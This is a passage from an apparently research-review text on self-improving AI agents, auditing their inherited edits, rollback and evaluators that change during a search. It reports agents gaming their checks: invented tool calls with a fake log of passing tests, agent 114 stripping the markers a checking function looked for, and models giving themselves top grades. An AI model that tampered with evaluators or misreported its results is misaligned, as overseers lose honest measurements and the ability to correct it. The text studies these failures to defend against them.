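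One experiment also let the agents rewrite the search process's rule for choosing parents. They began with random choice and soon wrote rules that balanced choosing high-scoring agents against choosing little-explored ones. The average test score over the two domains was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the researchers' fixed rule. None of these differences was significant, but the experiment gives no reason to let agents write this rule.

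### The removed markers

A self-modifying agent that can't change the scoring code can still affect its evaluation if the score depends on records that its own code produces. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found such a case while trying to fix a fault in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was working from a very long text, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result without calling the tool. In one log it reported six passing tests, none of which had run. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the invented log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as having passed.

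The researchers set the Darwin Gödel Machine to work on this fault. Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's code put markers into the record. A model that imitated the record would copy the markers into its own text, and a checking function searched that text for them. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, an agent earned one point for avoiding invented tool use and, if it did, could earn a second for using tools in every model call. The final score was the average over the three tasks. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from them during self-modification.

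Agent 96 was one of two agents that stood out in a run of 150 rounds. Its ancestors first improved the record of tool use to make invented calls easier to detect, then tried remedies such as deleting from the output any call that hadn't happened. Agent 96 was an honest but partial solution and scored 1.67, which is what an agent would get with two points on two tasks and one on the third.

Agent 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two edits in its lineage. The last edit removed the markers that the checking function looks for from the record and stored tool calls under different names. The function found no markers and reported that the fault was gone, although the model could still invent tool calls. This is evaluator tampering, because the edit changed the input to the scoring code. A comment in the code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format, so it could look like routine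 cleanup. It's unclear from the comment whether the model was trying to defeat the check, but the system would reward the edit either way.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that this kind of hacking was less frequent when the agents could not read the checking functions, though they give no rates. But the agents could still edit the code that wrote the markers. A safer design would have a program outside the agent's code run the tools and keep its own list of calls.

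The researchers found the exploit because the archive preserves every edit. If they had looked only at scores, they would have chosen agent 114 as the best. The rule for choosing parents would also have favored it, and its descendants would have started without the markers. Scoring agents by their clades wouldn't solve this, because descendants that inherited the exploit would also score well.

### Whether the gains hold up

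Legitimate edits to a harness are often modest. *BOXBOX* (2026) gives examples from a system that edits its own harness while making software faster. One edit added an instruction to alternate measurements of the old and new versions when a gain was close to the measurement noise. Another made the harness recover the session, rather than stop with an error, after the command shell closed. Such changes could help on many tasks. But a system that tests many versions of its harness also gets many attempts at the same tasks, and the extra attempts can raise its score even if the harness is no better.

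In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two explanations on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Every method except the single attempt had a budget of five rounds. They ran each method first without access to the tests, then with the tests as feedback. The table gives the average share of tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

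| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| One harness improved over all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| A separate harness improved for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Trying again worked best in both settings. The comparison with tests is somewhat unfair to an improved harness, because the tests pick out the successful attempt and an ordinary user wouldn't have them. A better harness should have the advantage of also working on new tasks, so the researchers improved the harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score stayed at 63.2%. With 34 tasks, each is worth about 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a small gain, but it would probably have detected one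 as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

The result may partly reflect the benchmark. The models already solved most of the tasks with a single tool for running commands, and their remaining failures may have had little to do with the harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover. With the same budget of actions, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness while playing raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. On five longer games and simulations from the EdgeBench benchmark, the average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7. However, the agent adapted its harness to each game separately, so these experiments don't show that a harness edited for one task would work on the next.

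*Self-Harness* (2026) reports that its harnesses improved both on the tasks used to propose changes and on a second set of tasks, for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was from 44.4% to 85.0%. The system accepts a change only if it passes a check meant to stop gains on one set from lowering scores on the other. If that check uses scores from the second set, as its purpose implies, that set serves as validation data and its scores are somewhat too high. But selection alone could hardly produce a gain of 40 points.

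Differences between models may explain much of this disagreement. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the model that writes changes to a harness from the model that uses them. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 already solved 74.2% of tasks and gained only 2.6 points from a revised harness. Qwen3-235B started at 20.7% and gained 19.3 points, while Qwen3-32B started at 3.6% and gained 4.4. On a separate benchmark of written procedures, Qwen3-32B opened a relevant procedure in only 25% of its runs, and it followed the instructions in only 14% of those cases. Each gain is the best result from three writing models, so the figures are slightly inflated. The Darwin Gödel Machine started at 20% on SWE-bench, close to Qwen3-235B's starting score, with an older model and a clumsy file editor, so it had much to gain from a better harness.

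The choice of model to write the changes mattered much less. The best and worst models in this role differed by at most 3.1 points on any of the three benchmarks. On the benchmark of written procedures, changes written by the small Qwen3.5-9B gained 3.8 points, while those by Opus 4.6 gained 2.3. This weakens the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, since Opus 4.6 is far better at coding but didn't write more useful changes.

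The choice of meta agent made a difference of about 0.6 in the hyperagents' transfer experiment, which seems to support the opposite conclusion, but the two experiments varied different things. Lin, Wu and colleagues gave every writing model the same instructions and let it change only prompts, memories and written procedures. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared meta agents whose code had changed, including their notes, records and checks. A team that wants better edits may therefore gain more from improving the editing procedure than from paying for a stronger model to write the changes. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the hyperagents started with a one-line instruction and a task agent that couldn't format its answers.

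## Auditing changes that later versions inherit

An agent that edits itself passes on its mistakes along with its improvements. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) defines an inherited change as one that the improvement procedure keeps and later generations start from. A faulty edit can affect every later task if it is in the code that does tasks, or every later edit if it is in the code that proposes or judges changes.

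Scores are a poor guide to whether a single edit is sound. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) analyzed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others. The average gain was 1.1 points, but chance variation between test runs could shift scores by about 3 points. Differences between agents also tended to pass to their children. If one parent scored 10 points higher than another, its children scored about 6.5 points higher.

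### Where an edit can go wrong

Wang, Zhang and Shao audit the edits themselves to find faults that don't show up in scores. They call an edit harness tampering if it raises measured performance without improving ability, or if it breaks a rule about how the loop should work. An auditor first identifies where in the loop the fault occurs (execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation), then which of seven obligations the edit breaks.

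| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score measures what its name implies | "Accuracy" counts any answer in the right format |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The loop saves an accuracy of 1.0 whatever the result |
| Procedural integrity | A step follows the procedure that governs it | Selection skips a required second test |
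| Access boundaries | The agent uses only what it may use | The agent reads held-out answers |
| Integrity of protected files | Protected content stays intact | An edit rewrites a safety test |
| Provenance | Each item has the correct source | One version's score appears under another's name |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Crashed tasks disappear from the average |

An auditor makes both decisions by comparing the code before and after the edit, without considering the model's intentions or any effect on the score. This makes the categories easier to apply, but an accidental bug can count as tampering.

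### How well auditors find bad edits

Real edits don't come with labels, so Wang and colleagues created a test with known answers. They took recorded changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows, and had GPT-5.6 Sol add pairs of edits to them. Both edits in a pair go in the same place and appear to do the same job, but only one breaks an obligation. Since the same model wrote both, an auditor can't find the bad one by recognizing the model's style.

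In the easier version of the test, the auditor judges lines that the researchers point out. In the harder version, it has to find the bad lines within the whole change. The last three columns of the table refer to the harder version.

| Auditor | Correct when shown the lines | Bad edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
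| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The trained Qwen model finds most of the bad edits but also flags most of the harmless ones. Luna offers the best value, although it detects faults more reliably than it classifies them. It assigned roughly 54% of the bad edits it found to the right part of the loop and 61% to the right obligation.

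These rates determine how much a flag is worth. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and 10 of them are bad. Luna would find 10 × 0.749 ≈ 7.5 of the bad ones and wrongly flag 90 × 0.063 ≈ 5.7 of the others. It would therefore flag about 13 edits, of which about 7.5, or 57%, are bad. In general, if a share b of all edits is bad, and an auditor finds a share r of the bad edits and flags a share f of the harmless ones, the share of its flags that are correct is

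rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If only one edit in 100 is bad, the share of Luna's flags that are correct falls to 11%, so a person would have to check about nine flags to find one real fault.

Luna would also miss 2.5 of the 10 bad edits. A person can dismiss a false alarm, but later versions inherit an edit the auditor missed. If an agent's earlier versions introduced five bad edits and Luna had an independent 74.9% chance of finding each, it would find all five only 0.749⁵ ≈ 24% of the time. Sol would miss about 1.3 of the 10 but raise about three more false alarms.

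### What the audit found in real runs

Wang and colleagues used Luna to audit published runs of four self-improvement systems. They also audited ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own harness. Where the records allowed, they traced the ancestry of the best agent at the end of each run and counted the findings still present in it.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
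|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These are one model's findings, and people inspected only a sample of them. Each iteration can contain many edits, which gives Luna many chances to raise a false alarm. If a clean iteration contained ten edits as hard to judge as the harmless ones in the test, Luna would flag at least one of them with a probability of

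1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

Ordinary edits are probably easier to clear than the harmless test edits, which the researchers designed to resemble bad ones. Even so, the table probably overstates how many iterations contain a real fault.

Many of the findings also show no evident intent to cheat. Procedural integrity accounts for 50% of the findings in Hyperagents and 41% in ADAS, and an agent can break a procedure by carelessly skipping a step.

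The ranking doesn't support a simple link between self-modification and tampering. ADAS has the highest rate, although its designing agent never changes, possibly because it writes a whole new agent in each iteration, which gives the auditor more code to object to. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) classes both ADAS and AFlow as systems that optimize a designated product, as opposed to agents that edit their own harness, yet ADAS has the highest rate in the audit and AFlow the lowest.

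The evidence that faults persist is stronger. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present after 80 to 100 iterations. At about one finding per iteration, five or six edits could produce the total in Hyperagents' best agents if nothing removed the faults, so these results don't show that selection favors bad edits. False alarms accumulate too, because a harmless edit that Luna wrongly flagged counts against every descendant that keeps it.

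Later versions can also inherit good behavior. Salesforce's DarwinX edits an agent's harness and favors versions that solve more tasks without losing many that their parents could solve. It retests promising versions before building on them. When Zhang, Dai and colleagues audited 370 successful runs on command-line tasks, they found one real shortcut and no cheating built into the harness. On 1,260 browser tasks, the number of runs with forbidden shortcuts fell from 293 with the original harness to 17 with the evolved one. Safeguards that operate during a run may explain part of this improvement. The audit examined the agent's behavior, not its edits, so its figures aren't comparable with Luna's.

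### Why a known fault can stay in use

Finding a fault doesn't remove it, and *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after one is found. The study used small programs that must respect permissions when they act. Language models, which stayed unchanged themselves, repeatedly edited the programs, usually to make them cheaper to run, with instructions to preserve every permission rule.

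One edit made the program store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the user's access token had a new version number. The edited program used fewer resources and passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that revoking a permission further up a chain of delegation also canceled the user's permission, without changing the token's version number. The original program still worked because it checked permission for every request, but the edited one relied on the stored result and kept acting after the user's permission had been canceled.

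The researchers ran 48 searches using selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and from OpenEvolve, an open-source program-search system, and changed a rule after round 8. In 22 searches, selection by old scores still chose an unsafe program at round 100, although each of those archives contained a correct program. In one case, the chosen program had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero on the current tests. Correct programs had been available since round 9.

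When the researchers ranked the same archives by current test results, the top program from each of the 48 searches passed. On combinations of events that the tests didn't cover, 6 of these 48 programs were unsafe, compared with 24 under the old scores. Updating the scores therefore prevented most of the unsafe selections, but the tests still missed some.

A fault can survive even when the rules stay the same. Some loops keep the current program if no new one passes, even if the current program has just failed the same tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared this rule with one that returns to the original program, using the same failed programs and proposed repairs. In the 14 cases where every candidate failed, keeping the current program never restored safety, while returning to the original always did.

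The starting point for repairs matters too. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of repairs when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point.

Another comparison comes close to isolating the effect of inheritance. On tasks about user consent, the models edited the latest program in 72 searches and the original program in another 72. In each group, just over 60 searches selected an unsafe program at some point. But 48 of the searches that edited the latest program ended with an unsafe one, compared with 7 of those that edited the original. Inheritance made the faults last longer without making them noticeably more common. The programs couldn't alter the tests, and the same models did the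 editing in both groups, so neither access to the evaluator nor a higher level of search explains the difference.

Validated rollback, in which the loop returns to an earlier program only if that program passes the current tests, can avoid these failures and still keep much of the improvement. Across 288 searches on four kinds of task, always editing the latest program reduced running costs by 60.9% on average, but only 193 searches ended with a fully correct program. With validated rollback, all 288 did, and running costs fell by 43.5%.

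The savings don't include the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the improvements saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including testing was about 35% below the original program's. These experiments had a correct original program and reliable tests, and a team with a self-modifying coding agent may have neither.

### The order of an audit

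The team should compare each new version with its parent before using it to produce further versions. The comparison has to cover all the changed code, because faults occur in different places in different systems. Evaluation accounted for 59% of the findings in Hyperagents, while execution accounted for 42% in ADAS. Luna's test cost less than half a cent per case, so a model can screen every edit. People can then read the flagged edits, along with a random sample of the others to estimate how many bad edits the model misses.

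*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also recommends comparing how the old and new versions behave in a fixed set of situations. The new version may do its tasks equally well but use more tools or skip a required confirmation. If so, the team should restrict the change, set it aside or have a person review it.

If an edit is bad, the team needs to trace it back to the version where the fault first appeared and forward to every version that inherited it. This requires a record of each version's parent, the exact edit and the tests used to judge it. The published ADAS runs don't contain enough of this information to reconstruct a lineage. Chen and colleagues advise saving the lineage before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence.

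A fault can also spread through an agent's notes, summaries and saved tools. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that evolving agents created and reused insecure tools. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a repair method that looks for recorded dependencies on the fault, rather than assuming that everything the agent created later is affected. Without such records, the team might have to discard everything the agent produced after the fault appeared.

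The team should then rerun the search from the last clean ancestor. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that flawed benchmarks can leave faults in later versions of self-modifying coding agents, and that these faults often persist after further evolution on clean benchmarks. The clean ancestor also needs to pass the current tests. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the permission rules, they checked the latest program in each of 72 searches that had passed all the old tests. Twenty of these programs were unsafe under the new rules.

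Comparing the rerun with the original search can show how much of the gain depended on the fault, but one rerun may not be enough. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can improve a harness and found that scores for identical copies of one harness differed by up to 2.2 points.

Finally, the team should withdraw every descendant that inherited the fault, including low-scoring versions that could still become parents. Descendants can inherit permissions as well as code. If an agent may spend $100 and two descendants each inherit that limit, the two descendants can spend $200 in total. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, prevent this overspending with a ledger that the agents can't modify. Revoking an ancestor's permission also blocks every descendant whose authority depends on it, even one that was offline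 at the time. A restored version counts as a new generation and needs fresh authorization, so it can't spend the same budget again.

If no version passes the current tests, the team should pause the agent while looking for a repair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested repairs in 24 searches where a rule change had made every stored program invalid, including the original. The repairs produced a correct program after one round in 23 searches and after two rounds in the other.

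Agents don't reliably return to a better version on their own. In one Evo-Bench run, Qwen3.6-27B raised its harness's score to 49.7 before a faulty edit crashed 159 of 160 tasks. Its later repairs brought the score back to only 45.4. The model could have restored the better version, but it attributed most of the gap to noise and submitted the repaired one. Of the three runs that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, only one ended with its best version. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

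Rolling back every affected version also discards good edits. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) identifies the central challenge as correcting unsafe dependencies without losing the benefits of experience. One option is to add the good edits back to the clean ancestor one at a time and test after each. Rolling back the agent's code cannot reverse a payment the agent has already made, and the team can repair only the descendants it has found. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that a recovery report list both the descendants the team repaired and tested and those it could not reach.

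## Replacing the evaluator during the search

In the permission experiments, people wrote new tests when the rules changed. A search can also develop new evaluators itself and switch to one partway through a run. Switching can overcome the limits of a fixed test, but the search could also raise its scores by lowering the standard.

### Reasons to change an evaluator

A test stops guiding a search once all the good candidates pass it. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had a language model review papers written by AI agents. With one fixed reviewer, the search ended with a writer whose 75 validation papers all passed review, although people had accepted only half of the human-written papers in the dataset. The reviewer's decisions could no longer be used to distinguish better writers from worse ones.

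Some tasks, such as writing papers or proofs, have no dataset that can score new output, so the search needs a judge. By contrast, a program that reviews papers can be tested against past conference decisions, and one that grades proofs can be tested against human grades.

A stronger agent may also need a more careful judge. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) points out that weak agents can fail in obvious ways, while a strong one can produce plausible work whose errors take closer inspection to find.

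A search can exploit flaws in a fixed judge. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) examines two models trained to write code, one rewarded by running tests and the other by an AI judge. In a repeat experiment, both produced many invalid programs but kept high scores from AI judges. The judges missed serious faults, but training against a judge can't be the only cause of the invalid programs, because the model trained with tests also produced them.

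A fixed judge can also remain reliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge once and then froze it. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps. If a team can check its judge against known answers during a run, it may not need to replace the judge.

### Drift when a system grades itself

In the simplest case of an evaluator that changes with the system, the system evaluates itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward. Like the chess agent that could set its own utility to 1, the model gets the most reward by always giving itself the top grade, even for nonsense.

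Scores can become less accurate even when a model tries to judge its answers properly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on grade-school math problems. The model wrote several answers to each question, judged them without seeing the correct answer, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

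If A is the share of correct answers, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − A)F − AM.

The gap can't exceed 1 − A, where A is the model's accuracy. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing written reasoning, so the gap could be as large as 80 points. On a similar test where the model could reason in writing, it got about 84% of answers right and the gap was only 9 points.

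This can happen even if the judge stays the same. Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the errors had become more convincing. Even a panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Replacing one judge with another therefore doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

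Two changes did help. The inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded answers for matching the correct one. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. This second change works only for problems the judge can solve.

A few trusted labels can prevent a collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy eventually fell sharply while its self-assigned reward kept rising, but training remained stable when 1% of the prompts came with correct answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse in a model that rewarded itself for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

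Shorter runs may not need labels. Gao and colleagues' system alternates between revising an agent's instructions and revising its grader's, without using labels for the revisions. It normally uses a labeled set to choose the best versions and decide when to stop, but it did about as well with a fixed budget and no labels. Still, a team without labels can't tell whether its own run has drifted. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving. The system changed its own evaluator in 14 of them, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes.

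### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator change, but ties each change to an *anchor*, a fixed set of trusted labels. For paper reviewing, the anchor consists of 100 human-written papers with their accept or reject decisions. The system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so it chooses which agent to edit by the results of that agent's descendants. Each version in its archive is a folder of code containing a writer, a reviewer and a meta agent that can edit all of it. A run goes as follows:

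1. The system freezes one reviewer, which scores every writer until the next checkpoint. The period between checkpoints is an epoch.
2. During the epoch, the search creates edited folders and tests existing ones. The frozen reviewer accepts or rejects the writers' papers. The reviewers in the folders, meanwhile, judge papers from the anchor and become challengers.
3. At the checkpoint, the system compares the frozen reviewer with the challengers by their results on the anchor. The one with the highest cautious estimate wins, and a tie keeps the current reviewer.
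4. If a challenger wins, the system freezes it and erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the reviewers' own anchor results, which don't depend on who held the job.
5. The next epoch starts. The system rescores an old writer only when the search returns to it, using stored papers where it can.

The cautious estimate is a low but plausible value for a reviewer's accuracy. It is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong decisions the reviewer has made. A reviewer who is right five times out of five gets 0.61, while one who is right 90 times out of 100 gets 0.84, so a short lucky streak rarely puts a reviewer first.

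Checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, rescoring everything at every checkpoint would require at most 16,383 repeated scores, compared with about 75 million for rescoring everything after each evaluation.

### Why the old scores have to go

Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 32 of 40 papers by writer A before a stricter reviewer replaced it. The new reviewer accepts 3 of 10 papers by A and 5 of 10 by a new writer, B, so B is better by the only standard applied to both. But if the system kept the old scores, A would have 35 acceptances out of 50, or 70%, against 50% for B, and the search would keep building on A. At these rates, the new reviewer would have to judge more than 60 papers by A before A's combined acceptance rate fell below B's.

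Scaling down the old scores wouldn't reliably fix this. The lenient reviewer may have favored A's fluent prose in particular, so a correction that suits A could be wrong for other writers.

Iacob and colleagues tested a version that kept the old scores. After each replacement, its ranking of agents had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the previous ranking, so the new reviewer had little influence. With erasure, the correlation settled well below 1. Erasure therefore changes the search, but the results don't show that it produces better reviewers. The reviewers' accuracy on the anchor was 95.0% with erasure and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of error of about 10 points.

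Erasure also leaves the agents' code in place, so the archive still contains agents that the search created because the old reviewer scored their parents highly. If the old reviewer rewarded an exploit, these agents may still use it, and the new reviewer has to detect it.

Scores from different epochs still can't be compared after erasure. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed reference puts the evaluators on one scale, but not the outputs they grade. To measure progress, the team has to score the first and last writers with the same evaluator, preferably one from outside the search.

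### How much a replacement can lose

Write Q(e) for the exact score of evaluator e on the whole anchor and b(e) for the estimate that the system uses. Suppose every estimate is within h of the exact score. The new evaluator won, so b(new) is at least b(old). Therefore

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − h ≥ b(old) − h ≥ Q(old) − 2h.

The system can overestimate the new evaluator by h and underestimate the old one by h, so one replacement can lower the exact score by up to 2h. With h = 0.02, for example, the system would replace an evaluator with an exact score of 0.90 and an estimate of 0.88 with one that has an exact score of 0.861 and an estimate of 0.881.

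Each further replacement can lose another 2h. After k replacements, the guarantee is only

Q(after k replacements) ≥ Q(at the start) − 2hk.

Five replacements with h = 0.02 could lower the exact score from 0.90 to 0.70, although each one looked like an improvement. The losses can add up like this only if the estimates change between checkpoints. The evaluator that won with an estimate of 0.881 would later have to be estimated near 0.841 for an even worse one to beat it. If each evaluator's estimate stayed the same throughout the run, the winning estimate could only rise, and the total loss could never exceed 2h.

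Exact scoring removes the loss. If every contender judges the whole anchor and the system compares their raw scores, h is zero and each replacement must raise Q. With 100 equally weighted items, each gain is at least 0.01, so a run that starts at 0.80 can make at most 20 replacements.

The cautious estimate makes the formal guarantee much weaker. An evaluator that judges all 100 items and gets 90 right has an exact score of 0.90 but an estimate of 0.84, so h is at least 0.06. Over 11 replacements, the number in one of the system's runs, the bound would allow a loss of 1.32, which is more than the whole scale. The real risk is smaller because the cautious estimate ranks contenders in the same order as their raw scores when all have judged the same number of items. Errors arise when some have judged more items than others, or when each has judged a different part of the anchor.

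### Results checked against tests and human labels

The comparison system, HGM-H, combines the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search with the editable meta agent of Hyperagents, but keeps its evaluators fixed. The table shows how the best agents from each search did on held-out tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the coders ran at low reasoning effort, as they had during the search.

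| Task | What checks the result | Red Queen Gödel Machine | HGM-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 tasks | Tests | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot, 166 tasks | Tests | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Paper reviewing, 100 papers | Human decisions | 84% | 88% |
| Paper writing, 100 papers | Four model reviewers | 40.5% | 21.8% |
| Proof writing, 20 problems | Three model graders | 4.33 out of 7 | 3.73 out of 7 |

The difference is two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot. At high reasoning effort, the DeepSWE scores were 85.7% and 82.1%, a difference of one task. On Polyglot, the Red Queen Gödel Machine also used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens in its search. Both systems used the benchmarks' tests to select coders, so the evolving code reviewer supplemented a fixed evaluator rather than replacing it.

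Better reviewing probably does not explain the DeepSWE gain. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times, but the best coder appeared after only three replacements. Every reviewer between the first and the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. The search may have benefited in another way, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed both the coder and the reviewer or changed code they shared. The difference was only two tasks, so luck could also explain it.

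The results for the evaluators themselves are mixed. The fixed-evaluator search found the more accurate paper reviewer, as the table shows. For proof grading, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a University of Cambridge news article, reports that the evolved graders had a 9% advantage in agreement with human grades. The research team describes the work as preliminary.

### Results checked by model judges

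Paper writing shows the largest gain, but no human expert judged the generated papers. The panel that judged them combined reviewers from earlier systems with one from the Red Queen Gödel Machine's own run. Without that reviewer, average acceptance would be 43.7% against 25.7%, so it doesn't account for the system's advantage. The larger search budget doesn't account for it either. Finding the best writer took about five times as many tokens as finding HGM-H's, but another writer, found with nearly the same number as HGM-H's, reached 38.8%.

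A bias shared by all the reviewers is harder to rule out. Chen and colleagues use λ for how strongly the final judge shares the bias of the judge that guided the search. The final judge then overstates the true gain by λ times the growth in that bias. Suppose the search makes papers more fluent but no sounder, and the added fluency raises the search reviewer's acceptance rate by 20 points. If the final panel is half as susceptible to fluency, λ is 0.5 and the panel's acceptance rate rises by 10 points. Zhou's panel of three models shows that judges from different developers can share such a bias.

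The proof-writing result is even weaker. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Without the system's own grader, the scores are 4.03 and 3.60. A human-designed prover scored 4.07 with all three graders and earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of gradings compared with 48.3%.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine also tries to correct a bias toward machine-written papers. The best reviewer from the HGM-H search accepted 45% of human-written papers but 64 to 86% of machine-written ones, depending on the writer. The system builds an *adversarial pool* of machine-written papers that displaced reviewers had accepted. Half of a later reviewer's score comes from accepting human-written papers that should be accepted, a quarter from rejecting human-written papers that should be rejected, and a quarter from rejecting papers in the pool.

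The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29 to 31% of those by the new writers. It matched human decisions on 80% of papers, down from 84% for an earlier reviewer in the same run. These figures imply that it rejected 19 of the 50 papers that people had accepted, compared with 12 for the earlier reviewer. The similar acceptance rates also don't prove that it treated both groups equally, because nobody established how good the machine-written papers were. If they were worse than the human-written ones, the reviewer still accepted too many of them.

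The pool also weakens the guarantee. The 2h bound now applies to the combined score, and the pool changes after each replacement. Anchor accuracy can therefore fall, even with exact scoring, if a reviewer offsets the loss by rejecting more of the pool.

### What stays outside the loop

Iacob and colleagues describe their system as "pulling the evaluation criterion itself inside the loop". This is true of the reviewer that scores the writers, because the meta agent can rewrite the reviewer's instructions, code and tools, and the search selects which reviewer to use next. But the agents can't change the anchor, the split into training, validation and test data, the code that runs and scores them, or the rules for replacement. The meta agent sees results only on the training data.

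The reviewers are therefore candidates in their own higher-level search, with the anchor as its fixed evaluator. The anchor still needs the usual protections, because an agent that could edit its labels could get any reviewer promoted.

Keeping the anchor out of the meta agent's reach doesn't prevent all interference, because the meta agent edits the writer and the reviewer together. Suppose an edit made the reviewer accept any paper containing a certain phrase and made the writer use that phrase. The human-written papers in the anchor wouldn't contain it, so the reviewer's score on them wouldn't drop. The adversarial pool could expose the problem after the reviewer is replaced, but a team can check sooner by having people label a sample of the writer's current papers.

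### When the anchor is weak

A very small anchor can prevent a collapse. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved a scoring method from ten labeled examples and many unlabeled outputs, then audited it on a second anchor that the search never used. Agents scored with this method improved 88 to 110% as much as agents scored with known answers or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the safeguards around the anchor, the method stopped detecting anything useful. But ten examples can't support fine comparisons, since each one is worth 10 percentage points.

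Even a larger anchor becomes less reliable with reuse, like any validation set. Exact scoring doesn't prevent this, because it only measures performance on the anchor's own items. A second anchor that the replacement rule never uses can show whether the apparent progress is real.

An anchor can also become outdated. The patches in the DeepSWE anchor came from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the search used the newer GPT-6 Astra. The improvements that earned reviewers promotion on the old patches carried over only partly to the new ones. On patches judged by both reviewers, balanced accuracy, which gives passing and failing patches equal weight, rose from 0.52 for an earlier reviewer to 0.64 for the final one, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A team can add recent, freshly labeled outputs to the anchor, but every contender then has to judge the new items too. Otherwise the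 team would again be mixing scores from two standards.

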